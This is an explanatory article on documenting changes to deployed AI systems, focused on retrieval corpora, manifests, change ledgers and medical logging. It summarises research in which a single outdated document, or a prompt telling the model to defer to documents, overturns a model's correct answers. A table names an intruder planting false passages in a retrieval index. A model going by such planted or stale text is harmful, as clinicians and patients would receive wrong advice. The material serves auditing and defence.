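# Recording changes to deployed AI models at test time, including retrieval corpora and injected knowledge

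## What produces the answer of a deployed AI model

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, using numbers called weights (often many billions of them) that it learned in training. The weights normally stay fixed after a company releases the model. The same model can still answer a question differently in March and April, because people change parts of the system around it, such as the documents it searches, the instructions placed before each question, and the filters on its output. Test time, also called inference time, is the period when a trained model is answering requests. Recording changes at test time means documenting them well enough to establish, months later, what system produced a particular answer.

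Knowing what produced an answer is urgent wherever someone may have to explain it later, and this need has been stated most clearly in medicine. By January 2025, at least 377 healthcare systems and providers in the United States had piloted or adopted generative AI tools, according to *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Rodman and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes MedLog, a protocol for logging every use of an AI model in clinical work.

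### The parts of the system

Two organisations usually share control. The provider supplies the model, and the deployer, such as a hospital, uses it in its work and adds parts of its own.

The provider supplies the model's weights. Given some text, the model uses them to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. According to *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic's page for developers who build on its Claude models, the weights behind a given model ID never change.

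The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the software puts before the user's request. It may set a tone, rule out certain topics or supply facts newer than the training data. Anthropic includes one at the start of every conversation in Claude's web and mobile apps and revises it from time to time. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that these revisions do not apply to developers who call the model through its API. The same Claude model can therefore receive different instructions from two people's software on the same day.

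Sampling settings, such as temperature and top_p, control how the software picks each token. At a low temperature, it nearly always picks the most likely token; at a high temperature, it picks less likely tokens more often. Top_p excludes the least likely tokens before the choice is made. Because the choice involves chance, the same input can give different outputs on repeated runs, as *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* (Ngo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes. Two different answers to the same question therefore do not prove that anyone changed the system. Deployers cannot always choose these settings. GPT-6 Astra, for example, accepts no custom temperature or top_p, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.

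Tools are outside software that the model can call during a task. In an example from Ngo and colleagues, the model requests a patient's earlier pathology reports from the laboratory's information system, and the returned text becomes part of the prompt before the model drafts a summary. Filters are separate programs, often small models themselves, that check requests or answers and block some of them. A router decides which model or server handles a request. All of these, along with the system prompt and sampling settings, are part of the runtime configuration, which is the set of instructions, settings and rules in force when a model runs. Memory is text saved from earlier sessions, such as a user's preferences, that the software puts back into the prompt later.

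Several of these parts work by changing the text that the model receives. Retrieval usually works this way too, and it is the part that a deployer is most likely to build and alter for itself.

### Retrieval, step by step

A model's training does not cover a client's files, a hospital's own rules or yesterday's news. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies this information by searching a document collection, called the retrieval corpus, and giving the model the passages it finds along with the question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name and distinguished the "parametric memory" in the weights from the "non-parametric memory" in a searchable index of Wikipedia.

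In an invented example, a hospital assistant answers staff questions about antibiotic dosing. It runs on weights W1 with system prompt P1, and for each question it retrieves three passages from index K1, which the hospital's pharmacists built from local guidelines. W1, P1 and K1 each refer to an exact version.

The work has two phases, which Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, call document indexing and output generation. During indexing, before anyone asks a question, software first cuts each document into passages, or chunks, because a whole guideline is too long to match against one question. Lewis and colleagues split the December 2018 Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. Fixed-length chunks are quick and predictable, but they cut text in mid-thought, as Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented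 Generation in the Agentic Era*. In the hospital's guidelines, a cut could leave a drug's name at the end of one chunk and its dose for patients with weak kidneys at the start of the next.

An embedding model, a second neural network, then turns every passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. The vectors and their passages make up the index, which is what the system searches. The corpus is the guidelines themselves, and the same corpus produces a different index if it is cut at different points or run through a different embedding model.

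The second phase starts when a question arrives, such as a doctor's question about the dose of vancomycin for an adult with poor kidney function. The same embedding model turns the question into a vector q, and the search compares q with the vector d of each passage. Lewis and colleagues scored each passage by the inner product d · q, which is calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Another common measure is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The system keeps the k passages with the highest scores, and at the hospital k is 3. If the best four passages score 0.91, 0.88, 0.84 and 0.83, the model receives the first three but not the fourth, even though it scored only 0.01 below the third.

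Many systems add a keyword search, which Tang and colleagues consider safer for proper names and identifiers, and merge the two rankings. Many also rerank, using a slower, more exact model to reorder the broad set of candidates from the first search before the final selection.

Software then pastes the remaining passages into the prompt with the standing instructions and the question, and the model generates its answer from all of this text. Kim and colleagues give a financial example in which the question is by what percentage revenue rose from 2023 to 2024. The search returns one passage giving revenue of $8 million for 2023, another giving $10 million for 2024, and an irrelevant one about a head office in Zurich. The system answers 25%. If someone replaced the second passage with one that gave $12 million, the correct answer would be 50%, even though the model's weights and the question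 were the same.

Lewis and colleagues built one index from Wikipedia as it stood in December 2016 and another from December 2018. They then asked the same model "Who is {position}?" with each index, for 82 world leadership positions whose holders had changed between those dates.

| Index | Correct for 2016 leaders | Correct for 2018 leaders |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

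The model was small by today's standards and the questions were simple, but the design isolates the effect of the index, and that effect is very large. Someone who knew only which model was used could not have predicted which president it would name.

It is less clear how far the weights can make up for a failed search. Kim and colleagues state that the model cannot compensate if the search misses the relevant information. On one public test set, Lewis and colleagues found that when none of the retrieved passages held the answer, their system still answered 11.8% of questions correctly, presumably from what the weights had absorbed in training. Both can be right, since Kim and colleagues have in mind systems whose documents are the necessary source. For example, a hospital's local dosing rule is unlikely to be in W1. But W1 may well contain some general dosing advice, so after a failed search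 the assistant could give a fluent answer that differs from the local rule, with no sign that the search had failed.

The hospital assistant follows a fixed path, with one search per question. In what Tang and colleagues call agentic RAG, the model decides during the task whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. The configuration alone then doesn't determine which searches take place, so anyone who wants a record of them has to log them as they happen.

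### Labels, manifests, ledgers and event records

A version label names a model or another component, and its issuer's policy determines how precisely it identifies that component. Since the 4.6 generation of Claude, an ID such as claude-sonnet-4-6 permanently refers to one snapshot, and an updated model gets a new ID. For some earlier models, Anthropic also accepts short aliases that point to the most recent dated snapshot. OpenAI intends the model behind its chat-latest label to change over time, and updated it on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. If a log contains only "chat-latest" and no date, a reader can't tell which weights were used.

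Even a pinned model ID does not cover the whole system. The request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while the ID stays the same, and Anthropic warns developers that such updates occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. Prompts can also change while the model's name stays the same. According to its *Model release notes*, OpenAI updated the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant on 22 January 2026 to make its default personality more conversational.

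A manifest lists the exact version of every component in force at one moment. The hospital's would include W1, P1, K1, the embedding model, the limit of three passages, the sampling settings, the filters and the tools. A content hash identifies a file more reliably than its name does, since a document called "guidelines_final" can keep that name through any number of edits. The hash is a short fingerprint computed from the file itself, and changing even a comma produces a different one. Hashing the manifest gives a single short string that identifies the entire state.

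A change ledger is an append-only list that records what was modified, when, by whom and why. OpenAI's changelog is fairly close to one. In the entry for 25 September 2026, OpenAI reports fixing a bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and advises customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. The fix did not change either model's name. A hospital that used one of them to read scanned charts might have noticed a jump in accuracy that week without having changed anything itself, and could have found a likely reason in the entry.

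However, a provider's record of changes doesn't cover those its customers make. Nobody at OpenAI knows when a pharmacist replaces a page of a hospital's guidelines. Customers may also not know when the provider changes a source that its models search. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released healthcare configurations of several models that search a dedicated index of medical sources when they use web search. The entry for this release gives no version for the index, and a hospital using it could not determine the version itself.

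An event record is the log entry for one use of a model. The *MedLog API Specification*, from Harvard's Zitnik Lab, requires MedLog's opening message to include a unique identifier, a timestamp, and entries for the model, the user, the patient or other target, and the inputs. Adding the manifest's hash to that message ties the answer to one exact state of the system. Without a manifest, an investigator has to start from a known state and apply the ledger's entries one by one up to the time of the answer, which works only if no entry is missing.

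A RAG system can save the passages it retrieved, and Ngo and colleagues rightly count this traceability among the method's strengths. But the saved passages show only what the model received. If the passage on kidney function was not among the three retrieved, an investigator needs the index itself to find out whether it ranked fourth or was missing from K1.

### Why a model card is not enough

Developers already document their models with model cards, which are structured summaries of a model's design, measured performance and known biases, and with data sheets, which describe the training data. The developer writes the card before deployment, so it cannot list K1, which the hospital built afterwards, P1, which the hospital wrote, or anything that later replaced either of them. Revising the card more often would not help much, because it describes a model that thousands of deployers may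 share, and investigating an incident requires knowing what one of them was running when it happened.

Ngo and colleagues advise laboratories to consider revalidating a system after changes to its model, prompts, task instructions, knowledge sources, interfaces or permissions. Model cards do not cover most of these items, and a laboratory can follow the advice only if it learns that something has changed.

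Noori and colleagues propose closing the gap in the event record itself. Under MedLog, the entry for the model should hold stable identifiers of the model and its version, with references to the model card and the data sheet. If there is no data sheet, the entry should identify the training data by version and name every database that the system searched for RAG or other knowledge injection. Knowledge injection here means any way of giving a trained model facts that it did not learn in its original training. Because a data sheet describes training data, a hospital that had one for W1 could, on a literal reading, leave K1 out of its records even if no other document mentioned it. The entry should also include any test-time edits to the model, whether or not a data sheet exists.

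## What counts as a test-time modification

Under MedLog, hospitals should record "test-time edits" to a model, but Noori and colleagues do not define the phrase. An early technical specification from the Zitnik Lab doesn't clarify it either, since the model entry is required but left empty in the sample request. One hospital might record only changes to the model's weights, while another might also record a new system prompt or a pharmacist's correction to a dosing guideline. Their logs would then differ even if both had made the same changes.

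### The definition

Each answer from a deployed system is a random draw from a probability distribution. In symbols:

y ~ P(y | x; W, S)

Here y is the answer that reaches the user, x is the request and the data sent with it, and W is the weights. S is everything else that persists between requests, such as the system prompt, the index, the sampling settings, the filters and any saved memory. For the hospital's antibiotic assistant, W is W1, and S includes P1, K1 and the limit of three passages. Retrieved passages have no separate symbol because the system produces them from x, W and S.

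A test-time modification is a change to W or S that happens after the model's release and outlasts one request.

Because y is sampled, answers can differ by chance alone, and how often they do depends on the question. The University of California San Diego's health system used a small Llama model to help fill in reports on sepsis care, sampling seven answers to each question about the same section of a patient's notes. Nothing changed between samples, yet two answers agreed on average only 86.4% of the time when the question was about signs of infection, compared with 95.4% across all questions. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 changed 25.5% of its answers to a radiology exam when researchers repeated the questions several months later. Some of those changes may be due to a modified model and others to chance. To separate the two, the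 researchers would need to know how often GPT-4 changed its answers when asked twice on the same day.

A test-time modification is a change to the system's state, whether or not its answers change. If a pharmacist rewrites the vancomycin passage in an assistant's retrieval corpus, that counts as a modification even if every question that week is about penicillin.

"After release" means after the provider released the model, not after the hospital's assistant went live. K1 and P1 count as modifications from their first versions, even though the assistant never ran without them, because the provider's documentation covers neither.

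The definition includes both W and S because the same correction can be made in either. *MedREK* (2025) describes two ways to correct a model's outdated medical knowledge without full retraining. Engineers can edit the weights, which risks disturbing unrelated facts, or leave the weights unchanged and have the system retrieve the correction when a question calls for it. If hospitals recorded only changes to weights, a corrected dose would appear in the log of a hospital that edited the weights but not in the log of one that used retrieval.

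The last condition is that the change outlasts one request, so that it could affect a later one. This excludes the temporary numbers that a model computes while it writes an answer. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also excludes these numbers from its category of test-time learning, unless the system uses feedback to update them or writes them to memory.

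### Extra computation, adaptation and new releases

A system can improve an answer by using more computation, for example by generating several answers and taking a majority vote, as the San Diego software did. Niu and colleagues call this test-time scaling and note that it typically leaves no change once the answer is complete, so taking the vote is not a modification. An engineer who cut the number of samples from seven to three to save money would be modifying the system, because the new number would apply to every later request.

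Test-time adaptation is harder to place. An algorithm adjusts the model to the data it meets in use, usually without anyone telling it the right answers. A well-known method called Tent, for instance, updates a small set of the weights so that the model's predictions on new data become more confident. That helps if confident predictions are usually right, and otherwise it can reinforce mistakes. Niu and colleagues treat adaptation as a special case of test-time learning, which they write as

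φ⁺ = Update(φ; D, F)

where φ is whatever state the system can write to, D is the data it has met in use, and F is any outside feedback. If the system keeps φ⁺ for later requests, the update is a test-time modification. If it restores φ after each request, as some methods do, it is not.

Test-time learning and test-time modification overlap only partly. Test-time learning can include refining a single input, which has no effect after the request ends. It doesn't include a pharmacist's edit to a guideline, because the edit doesn't come from data the system has processed. Niu and colleagues also exclude cases where a developer saves data from use and retrains the model offline. Under the definition here, the modification occurs when someone deploys the retrained weights, since saving the data doesn't change the running system.

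Similarly, when a provider releases W2 under a new model ID, W1 and the systems that run on it don't change. The hospital modifies its assistant when it switches from W1 to W2. The ledger needs an entry for the switch because staff may see the same window and name as before.

### When the patients or the measurements change

A system can also start giving different answers because the requests have changed. Guan and colleagues describe a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones. The inputs in training and in use follow different distributions, which they write as P_s(X) ≠ P_t(X). The model still responds to any particular patient as it did before.

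Clalit Health Services in Israel encountered a change of this kind. It uses a model to predict which chronically ill patients will be hospitalised within a year, so that nurses can follow up first with those at highest risk. One of the model's 48 inputs is the patient's latest result for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme measured in the blood. In March 2023 Clalit switched to a new LDH testing kit, and the distribution of results gradually moved away from that in the training data. The shift was presumably gradual because patients came back for testing at different times. Clalit was monitoring the model's inputs, noticed the shift in mid-2023 and traced it to the kit.

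Noori and colleagues simulated how the shift would have changed the risk scores by running the model on patient data at three-month intervals from June 2023 to September 2024, with and without a correction for the new kit. Eighteen months after the switch, nearly 10% of patients would have had a risk score that was off by more than 0.1 percentage points, and about 1% would have had a score that was off by more than one percentage point. These errors are small, and the simulation doesn't show that any patient missed a nurse's visit because of them. A similar shift in an input that the model relied on more heavily could have done more harm.

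The new kit was not a test-time modification, because it changed how a blood sample became one of the 48 numbers, a step that happened before the data reached the system. If Clalit had entered the same 48 numbers in February and April 2023, it would have got the same score. If Clalit had added a formula to its own software to convert the new results to the old scale, that would have been a modification, because the formula would have been part of S.

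A change can have a large effect without being a test-time modification. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system for breast cancer screening whose recall rate (the share of women called back for more tests) tripled after a software update to the mammography equipment. The AI model had not changed, so this wasn't a modification either, although its effect was far larger than that of most modifications. Hospitals have good reason to record such changes too, but in a separate list, because replaying an old request on the old system will not reveal them.

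A change in the right answer is also not a modification. If a new national guideline halved a dose and the hospital's pharmacists did nothing, the assistant's answer about that dose would become wrong even though W1, P1 and K1 had not changed.

A change in the patients sometimes leads to a modification. During the first wave of COVID-19, the pattern of sepsis alerts changed at several hospitals, and one of them temporarily switched its alerts off, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). Switching them off was a modification, and a ledger should record the pandemic as the reason.

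### Hard cases

A new laboratory value in a patient's record is an input because it is a fact about the patient whom the request concerns, and the system is supposed to respond to it. This holds even though the value persists between requests and, on a very literal reading, could be assigned to S. MedLog also classes such data as inputs. The same reasoning applies to the San Diego software, which used retrieval over patients' own notes. A new note about a patient is an input, but changing how notes are split into passages is a modification because it affects everyone.

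If the value is treated as an input, the way the hospital logs it matters. In a MedLog pilot in an intensive care unit in Bern, each log entry held pointers to cells in the hospital's database rather than the values themselves. This saves space, but if someone later corrected a cell without keeping the old value, the pointer would lead to a number that the model never received.

Live web search is the hardest case for this definition. It makes sense to limit S to things that someone running the system could freeze or replace. Read literally, the definition would include the whole web, because the web persists between requests and influences answers. Any edit to any page would then modify the hospital's assistant, and no ledger could record all those edits. With the limit, turning search on, changing the search engine or restricting it to certain sites is a modification. The pages a search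 returns are part of the input, and the event record should keep a copy because they may change. Changes to a provider's own index of medical sources do count as modifications, since the provider can freeze the index.

A remembered conversation is a modification if the software carries it into later sessions. Earlier messages within a single conversation are not, because the software resends them with each new message as part of x. Once the system has saved a note such as "this user works in paediatrics", two doctors who send the same question at the same moment can get answers drawn from different distributions. Part of S is then specific to each user, so a manifest for the whole hospital does not fully identify the system that either doctor used. MedLog can record this, since an event's log entry can include a snapshot of the memory.

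Overwriting a document under the same file name is a modification, because its passages change. A log of file names would not show the change, and a log of search scores might not either. *VersionRAG* (2025) gives an example in which two versions of the same method both score 0.92 for a question but lead to contradictory answers. The date to record is the day software rebuilds the index, because the assistant searches the index, not the original files. If a guideline is overwritten on Monday and the index is rebuilt on Thursday, the change may not affect any answer until Thursday.

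A changed alert threshold is also a modification. If a model gives a patient a risk of 0.62, the nurse gets an alert with a threshold of 0.6 but not with a threshold of 0.7. Rotalinti and colleagues class a changed threshold as a form of drift, alongside revised diagnostic criteria and inconsistent labelling. That grouping makes sense for a regulator who wants to know why performance has changed. It is unhelpful for record-keeping, because someone chose the new threshold and could have written it down, whereas nobody chooses most drift. A threshold can also determine what gets logged. In a MedLog pilot on tetanus in Vietnam, the system created a record only when the predicted probability passed 50%. If the team had raised that threshold to 60%, cases between the two values would have produced neither an alert nor a record.

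A lower-precision copy of the same weights is a modification. Providers often store each weight with fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run. This rounding changes W, if only slightly, and the effect can show in the model's output. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tried to distinguish, from outputs alone, pairs of commercial services that offered the same named model at different precisions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method scored 1.00 for a Qwen model, 0.85 for a Llama model and 0.67 for a DeepSeek model. The two services in each pair belonged to different companies, so something other than precision may explain the differences. That would still count as a modification, because any other setting that differed between the services would be part of S.

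Replacing the model behind an unchanged name is a modification, and it may be the hardest kind for a deployer to notice. The replacement can be legitimate, as when OpenAI updates the model behind chat-latest. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) advises developers to use a dated name, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20 in place of gpt-4o.

A provider could also commit fraud by answering a fraction of requests with a cheaper model while charging for the advertised one, and users could not detect this from any single response. The routing rule stays in place after each request, so adopting it is a modification of S. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a statistical test for such substitution. When a tenth of the answers came from a substitute, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time on each of 26 honest services.

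Tests of this kind cannot replace a provider's own records, partly because they are designed to ignore legitimate changes. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, the audit gave a score of 0.53 when a different model was answering and only 0.04 when the same model ran at a slightly different temperature. That suits fraud detection, but the temperature change is also a test-time modification, and the audit would almost always miss it.

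### Who makes the change

| Who makes it | Example | Why it may go unrecorded |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Revises a safety filter behind the same model ID | The deployer may never hear of it |
| Deployer | Rebuilds the index or moves an alert threshold | Staff may see it as routine maintenance |
| User | Saves a preference for later sessions | It affects only one person's answers |
| The system itself | Writes to memory or adapts to incoming data | Nobody decides to make the change |
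| Intruder | Plants a false passage in the index | The intruder wants it to stay hidden |

Who makes a change can depend on where the model runs. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) points out that, for industrial plants, a cloud model may change without notice even if the provider versions it, while a model on the plant's own computers changes when the operator updates it. According to Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, OpenAI has not always announced changes to ChatGPT or rolled them out to all users at once. Even an exact date may therefore not be enough to establish which version a user had.

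An organisation's change control normally starts when its own staff propose a change, so a provider's update can bypass it. *Recursive Governance* (2026) makes this point about AI agents. It proposes suspending an affected agent whenever the provider releases a new model version and reinstating it only after it passes validation again. This would disrupt a hospital that relies on the agent every day, and it works only if the hospital learns of the release.

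A system may change itself too often for a person to record every change. A model that adapts continuously could pass through thousands of states in a day, so software would have to record them. A mismatch between the index and the ledger can be a sign of an intruder. If the hash of the index has changed and no ledger entry explains it, someone has either forgotten to record a change or tried to conceal one.

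### Does the definition cover too much?

An engineer might object that this definition makes almost everything a modification. S includes the software and hardware that run the model, and Michaelov and colleagues list both among the things that can alter the model's behaviour. Even the better-documented parts change a lot. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) traced 12 dated releases of Anthropic's published system prompts for Claude Sonnet and found that each revision added or removed 1,319 words on average. A hospital that wrote an entry explaining the reasons for every such change would spend a lot of time on it, and the important entries would be hard to find.

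The definition leaves out a good deal, including new patients, new test kits, extra computation and models that the hospital hasn't adopted, but the engineer is right that what remains is very large. The obvious response is to record only material changes, meaning those likely to affect answers enough to matter for care. Rotalinti and colleagues offer some support for this when they accept, in discussing drift, that a shift below a certain level may have no clinical effect and need no action. There are also ways to estimate materiality in advance. The tutorial on industrial control recommends replaying recorded faults after every update and accepting the update only if the system still handles them correctly.

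People often learn which changes were material only afterwards. A set of recorded cases can reveal only the problems those cases test. If none of the hospital's test questions concerns vancomycin for patients with weak kidneys, the test won't detect that a rebuilt index has lost that passage. Rotalinti and colleagues warn that minor changes can have outsized consequences and that harm may appear some time after its cause. Noori and colleagues note a similar problem with selective logging, since a hospital that logs mainly the cases it already considers risky will have little data on the ordinary ones, where a slow failure might first show. Materiality also depends on the use. A change to image handling that a provider could reasonably consider trivial would matter to a hospital that reads scanned charts.

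A rule to record only material changes is also circular. To judge whether a change was material, staff have to compare the system before and after it, which requires a record of both states.

A workable compromise is to hash every component but describe only some changes. Whenever a component changes, software computes its new hash, updates the manifest and adds a line to the ledger with the time and the account responsible. This takes no human effort and very little storage. People write explanations only for changes that seem likely to matter, such as a new model, a revised prompt, an edited guideline or a changed threshold. If they judge wrongly, the damage is limited. Suppose a routine rebuild changes the index from K1 to K2 in March and nobody describes it. When a wrong vancomycin dose is discovered in June, the investigator can see from the manifests that only the index changed, compare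 K1 with K2, and find the missing passage.

That comparison is possible only if the hospital has kept K1. Nobody can rebuild a file from its hash, so the compromise reduces the writing required more than the storage. The hospital also can't hash weights or filters it has never held, so its manifest can contain only the provider's label and the date for those parts.

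## Changes to the retrieval corpus

A hospital that has kept K1 can compare it with K2 document by document, but the comparison is easy to misread because a change to one document can alter an answer that depended on a different document.

### Adding a document

Suppose a doctor asks the antibiotic assistant for the starting dose of vancomycin and doesn't mention the patient's kidneys. With K1, the search returns three passages, scoring 0.82, 0.79 and 0.77. The third gives the reduced dose for patients with kidney impairment, so the model adds a warning to its answer. A pharmacist then adds a sheet on how fast to infuse the drug, which turns K1 into K2. A passage from the new sheet scores 0.80 for the same question.

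| Passage | Score | Rank in K1 | Rank in K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 0.82 | 1 | 1 |
| Infusion rate (new) | 0.80 | not present | 2 |
| Monitoring blood levels | 0.79 | 2 | 3 |
| Reduced dose for kidney impairment | 0.77 | 3 | 4 |

The system gives the model only three passages, so the model no longer receives the reduced dose. Its answer still gives the correct standard dose but omits the warning. An investigator who searches K2 for the kidney passage will find it unchanged, and a comparison with K1 will show one addition and no deletions. The new sheet is accurate, and the pharmacist had no obvious reason to test questions about kidneys after adding it.

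Wang and Tallent (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, call this displacement and measure it. They indexed about 7,920 documents from a public search test set, ran 100 queries, and saved the top 50 results for each. They then added about 1,980 documents and reran the queries. On average, about 80% of the original results were still in the top 50. With one type of index, the share ranged from 64% to 92% across queries. The original results that remained always kept their order.

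Simple arithmetic predicts both results. The new documents made up 20% of the enlarged collection, so if they were as relevant as the old ones, they would take about 20% of the places. An old document's score depends only on its own vector and the question's, so new documents can push it down the list but can't change the order of the old ones. By the same arithmetic, if the hospital's corpus grew by a quarter, all three original passages would still be retrieved for only roughly half of the questions (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). Guidelines on skin care would displace far fewer of the vancomycin passages than this estimate implies, and a second vancomycin guideline would displace more.

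The guarantee about order doesn't hold for systems that add a keyword search. Common keyword formulas give a word less weight the more documents contain it. Fifty new documents about vancomycin would lower the weight of "vancomycin" in every search, which can reorder passages that nobody has edited.

A different list of passages doesn't always produce a different answer. Ning (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, tested this with a DeepSeek model that searched first one part of a large collection of web text and then all seven parts. The prompt and the limit of eight documents stayed the same. Since answers also vary by chance, the experiment drew two answers to each of 400 questions with each index, and an AI judge decided which answers stated the same fact. The measure was

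D = w − c

where w is how often two answers from the same index agreed, and c is how often answers from different indexes agreed. The result was 89.1% − 78.9%, or about 10 percentage points of disagreement that chance does not explain.

Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points because gains and losses mostly cancelled out. Of 800 paired answers, 46 stopped matching the reference answer and 34 began to match it. Another 155 changed from one non-matching answer to a different one, which doesn't affect accuracy. For 40 of the 400 questions, the system gave one answer both times with the small index and a different answer both times with the large one. For example, when asked about Darth Vader's Star Destroyer, it named the Devastator with the small index and the Executor with the large one. Ning concludes that rebuilding an index can amount to releasing new behaviour, even if the model stays the same.

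The change to the corpus was drastic, with an average of only 1.19 of the eight documents the same before and after, yet many answers survived. A hospital could compare the lists of retrieved passages before and after every update without running the model, but most of the differences would probably not matter. The effect was much smaller, about 2 points, on a second set of 200 trivia questions. The model could answer 68% of those without any documents, compared with 18% of the main set, which may be why the documents mattered less. If so, answers about a hospital's local rules should be especially sensitive to corpus changes, because the model has little other information about them.

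### Old versions that stay in the index

Editing a document amounts to deleting one version and adding another. If the old version is actually deleted, the edit usually affects answers directly, because the new passage takes the old one's place in the ranking. If both versions stay in the index, their scores may not distinguish the current one, as in VersionRAG's example of two contradictory versions with equal scores.

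*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) measured how often systems gave outdated values when asked about software facts, such as settings that had changed. An ordinary RAG system gave the outdated value for 15% to 40% of questions when it had to answer, depending on the test set, and for 5% to 30% when it could decline. A system that used a fixed rule for which fact replaces which, and removed old values before the search, gave outdated values for 0% to 3% of questions in both cases. Variants that relied on similarity between texts gave them 25% to 60% of the time, even when they could decline.

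An outdated document can also cause a model to get a question wrong that it would otherwise answer correctly. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had been reversed, 87 of them in medicine. They asked models about each case without documents, kept the questions a model answered correctly, and asked again with one outdated document in the prompt. The document overturned 30% of the correct answers from a Llama model and 37% of those from a Qwen model. When they also told the models in the prompt to follow the documentation over their prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%.

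A hospital has good reason to put that instruction in P1, because its local rules are supposed to override general advice. With up-to-date documents, the models followed the evidence in 97% to 100% of trials. This deference becomes dangerous when an outdated guideline is left in the corpus. Even with GPT-5.5, a stronger model that answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without documents, one outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

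These tests gave the model a single outdated document and nothing to contradict it, whereas a real search would often return the current version too. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested that situation with questions whose answers had changed between monthly snapshots of Wikipedia. They scored a correct answer as 1, an admission of uncertainty as 0 and a wrong answer as −1. Outdated passages lowered performance by at least 20% even when the search had also found the current one. Models scored worse when the search returned only outdated passages than when it returned nothing relevant, because with nothing relevant they tended to say they were unsure.

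Dating every passage isn't enough. Ouyang and colleagues had already given the model the current date and the date of each document's last change, and told it to prefer the latest information. An experiment by Ahmed and colleagues helps to explain why this falls short. For 50 of their reversals, they showed models the same old document twice and changed only the supposed date of the question, from before the reversal to after it. The answers changed little. When they also stated in the prompt when the old advice had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. An end date is therefore much more useful than a publication date, but publishers rarely go back and mark old guidelines as expired.

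Ranking newer passages higher helps somewhat. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, it reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could favour the outdated document. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) warns that sorting statements by when a system took them in can make results less relevant. This sorting can also treat an old document as new, for example when a pharmacist uploads a 2019 guideline again while tidying folders.

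### Deleting a document

Deleting a passage moves every passage below it up one place, the reverse of displacement. If the pharmacist removed the infusion sheet from K2, the kidney warning would return to third place. If someone removed the only document that answers a question, the search would still return three passages, but they would be less relevant.

Sometimes a deletion changes very little because the same information exists elsewhere. *Still Fresh?* (2026) compared two snapshots of the code collections used to answer a set of technical questions, and found that 202 of 203 questions still had supporting documents in the later one. Code that had disappeared from one project had often moved to another. Such copies help a programmer who needs an answer, but they also give a hospital withdrawing an unsafe dose a reason to check whether the same dose appears in a ward handbook.

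Deleting every old version can also remove facts that people still need. *NuggetIndex* (2026) tested a system that kept only the latest snapshot on questions about facts that change over time. The system almost never contradicted itself, but it recovered none of the facts that the questions needed. The hospital's assistant rarely needs last year's dose to answer a doctor, but an investigator may need it badly. The old version should therefore be removed from the live search but kept in storage.

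### Retracted and corrupted documents

When a journal retracts a paper, the copy in a hospital's index usually stays unchanged, with the same hash. The test-time modification happens when someone marks the paper as retracted or removes it from the index. The retraction is not a test-time modification, for the same reason that a new national guideline is not. The ledger should show how long after the retraction someone changed the index.

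Commercial tools often fail to do this. Between June and September 2025, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026, *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*) asked nine AI tools five questions about each of 15 retracted articles, ranging from an overview of the topic to the reason for the retraction. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for eight articles. Three tools made specifically for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) did not answer all five correctly for any article. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several of these tools use their own databases, which are not regularly synchronised with sources such as PubMed, the main index of medical papers. That is plausible, but they couldn't inspect the databases, and they acknowledge that faulty reasoning by the model could also be the cause. If the tools published the version and date of their indexes,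 outsiders could begin to distinguish between these two causes.

*AI misuse of retracted literature* put 93 questions, each based on a retracted stem-cell paper, to three chatbots. ChatGPT based 74 of its answers on retracted articles, Grok 3 based 53, and DeepSeek only one. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the specific article behind a question, so DeepSeek may have used fewer retracted articles because it found fewer of them, rather than because it was better at recognising retractions.

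A corpus that contains a retracted paper will rarely mention the retraction. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) examined 145 retracted papers in peS2o, a large collection of scientific papers, and found that for 79% of them nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. Developers use peS2o for training rather than retrieval, but a hospital that indexed a similar collection would presumably have the same gap. It would need to check its documents against an outside list such as OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research that correctly flagged 392 of 397 retracted papers.

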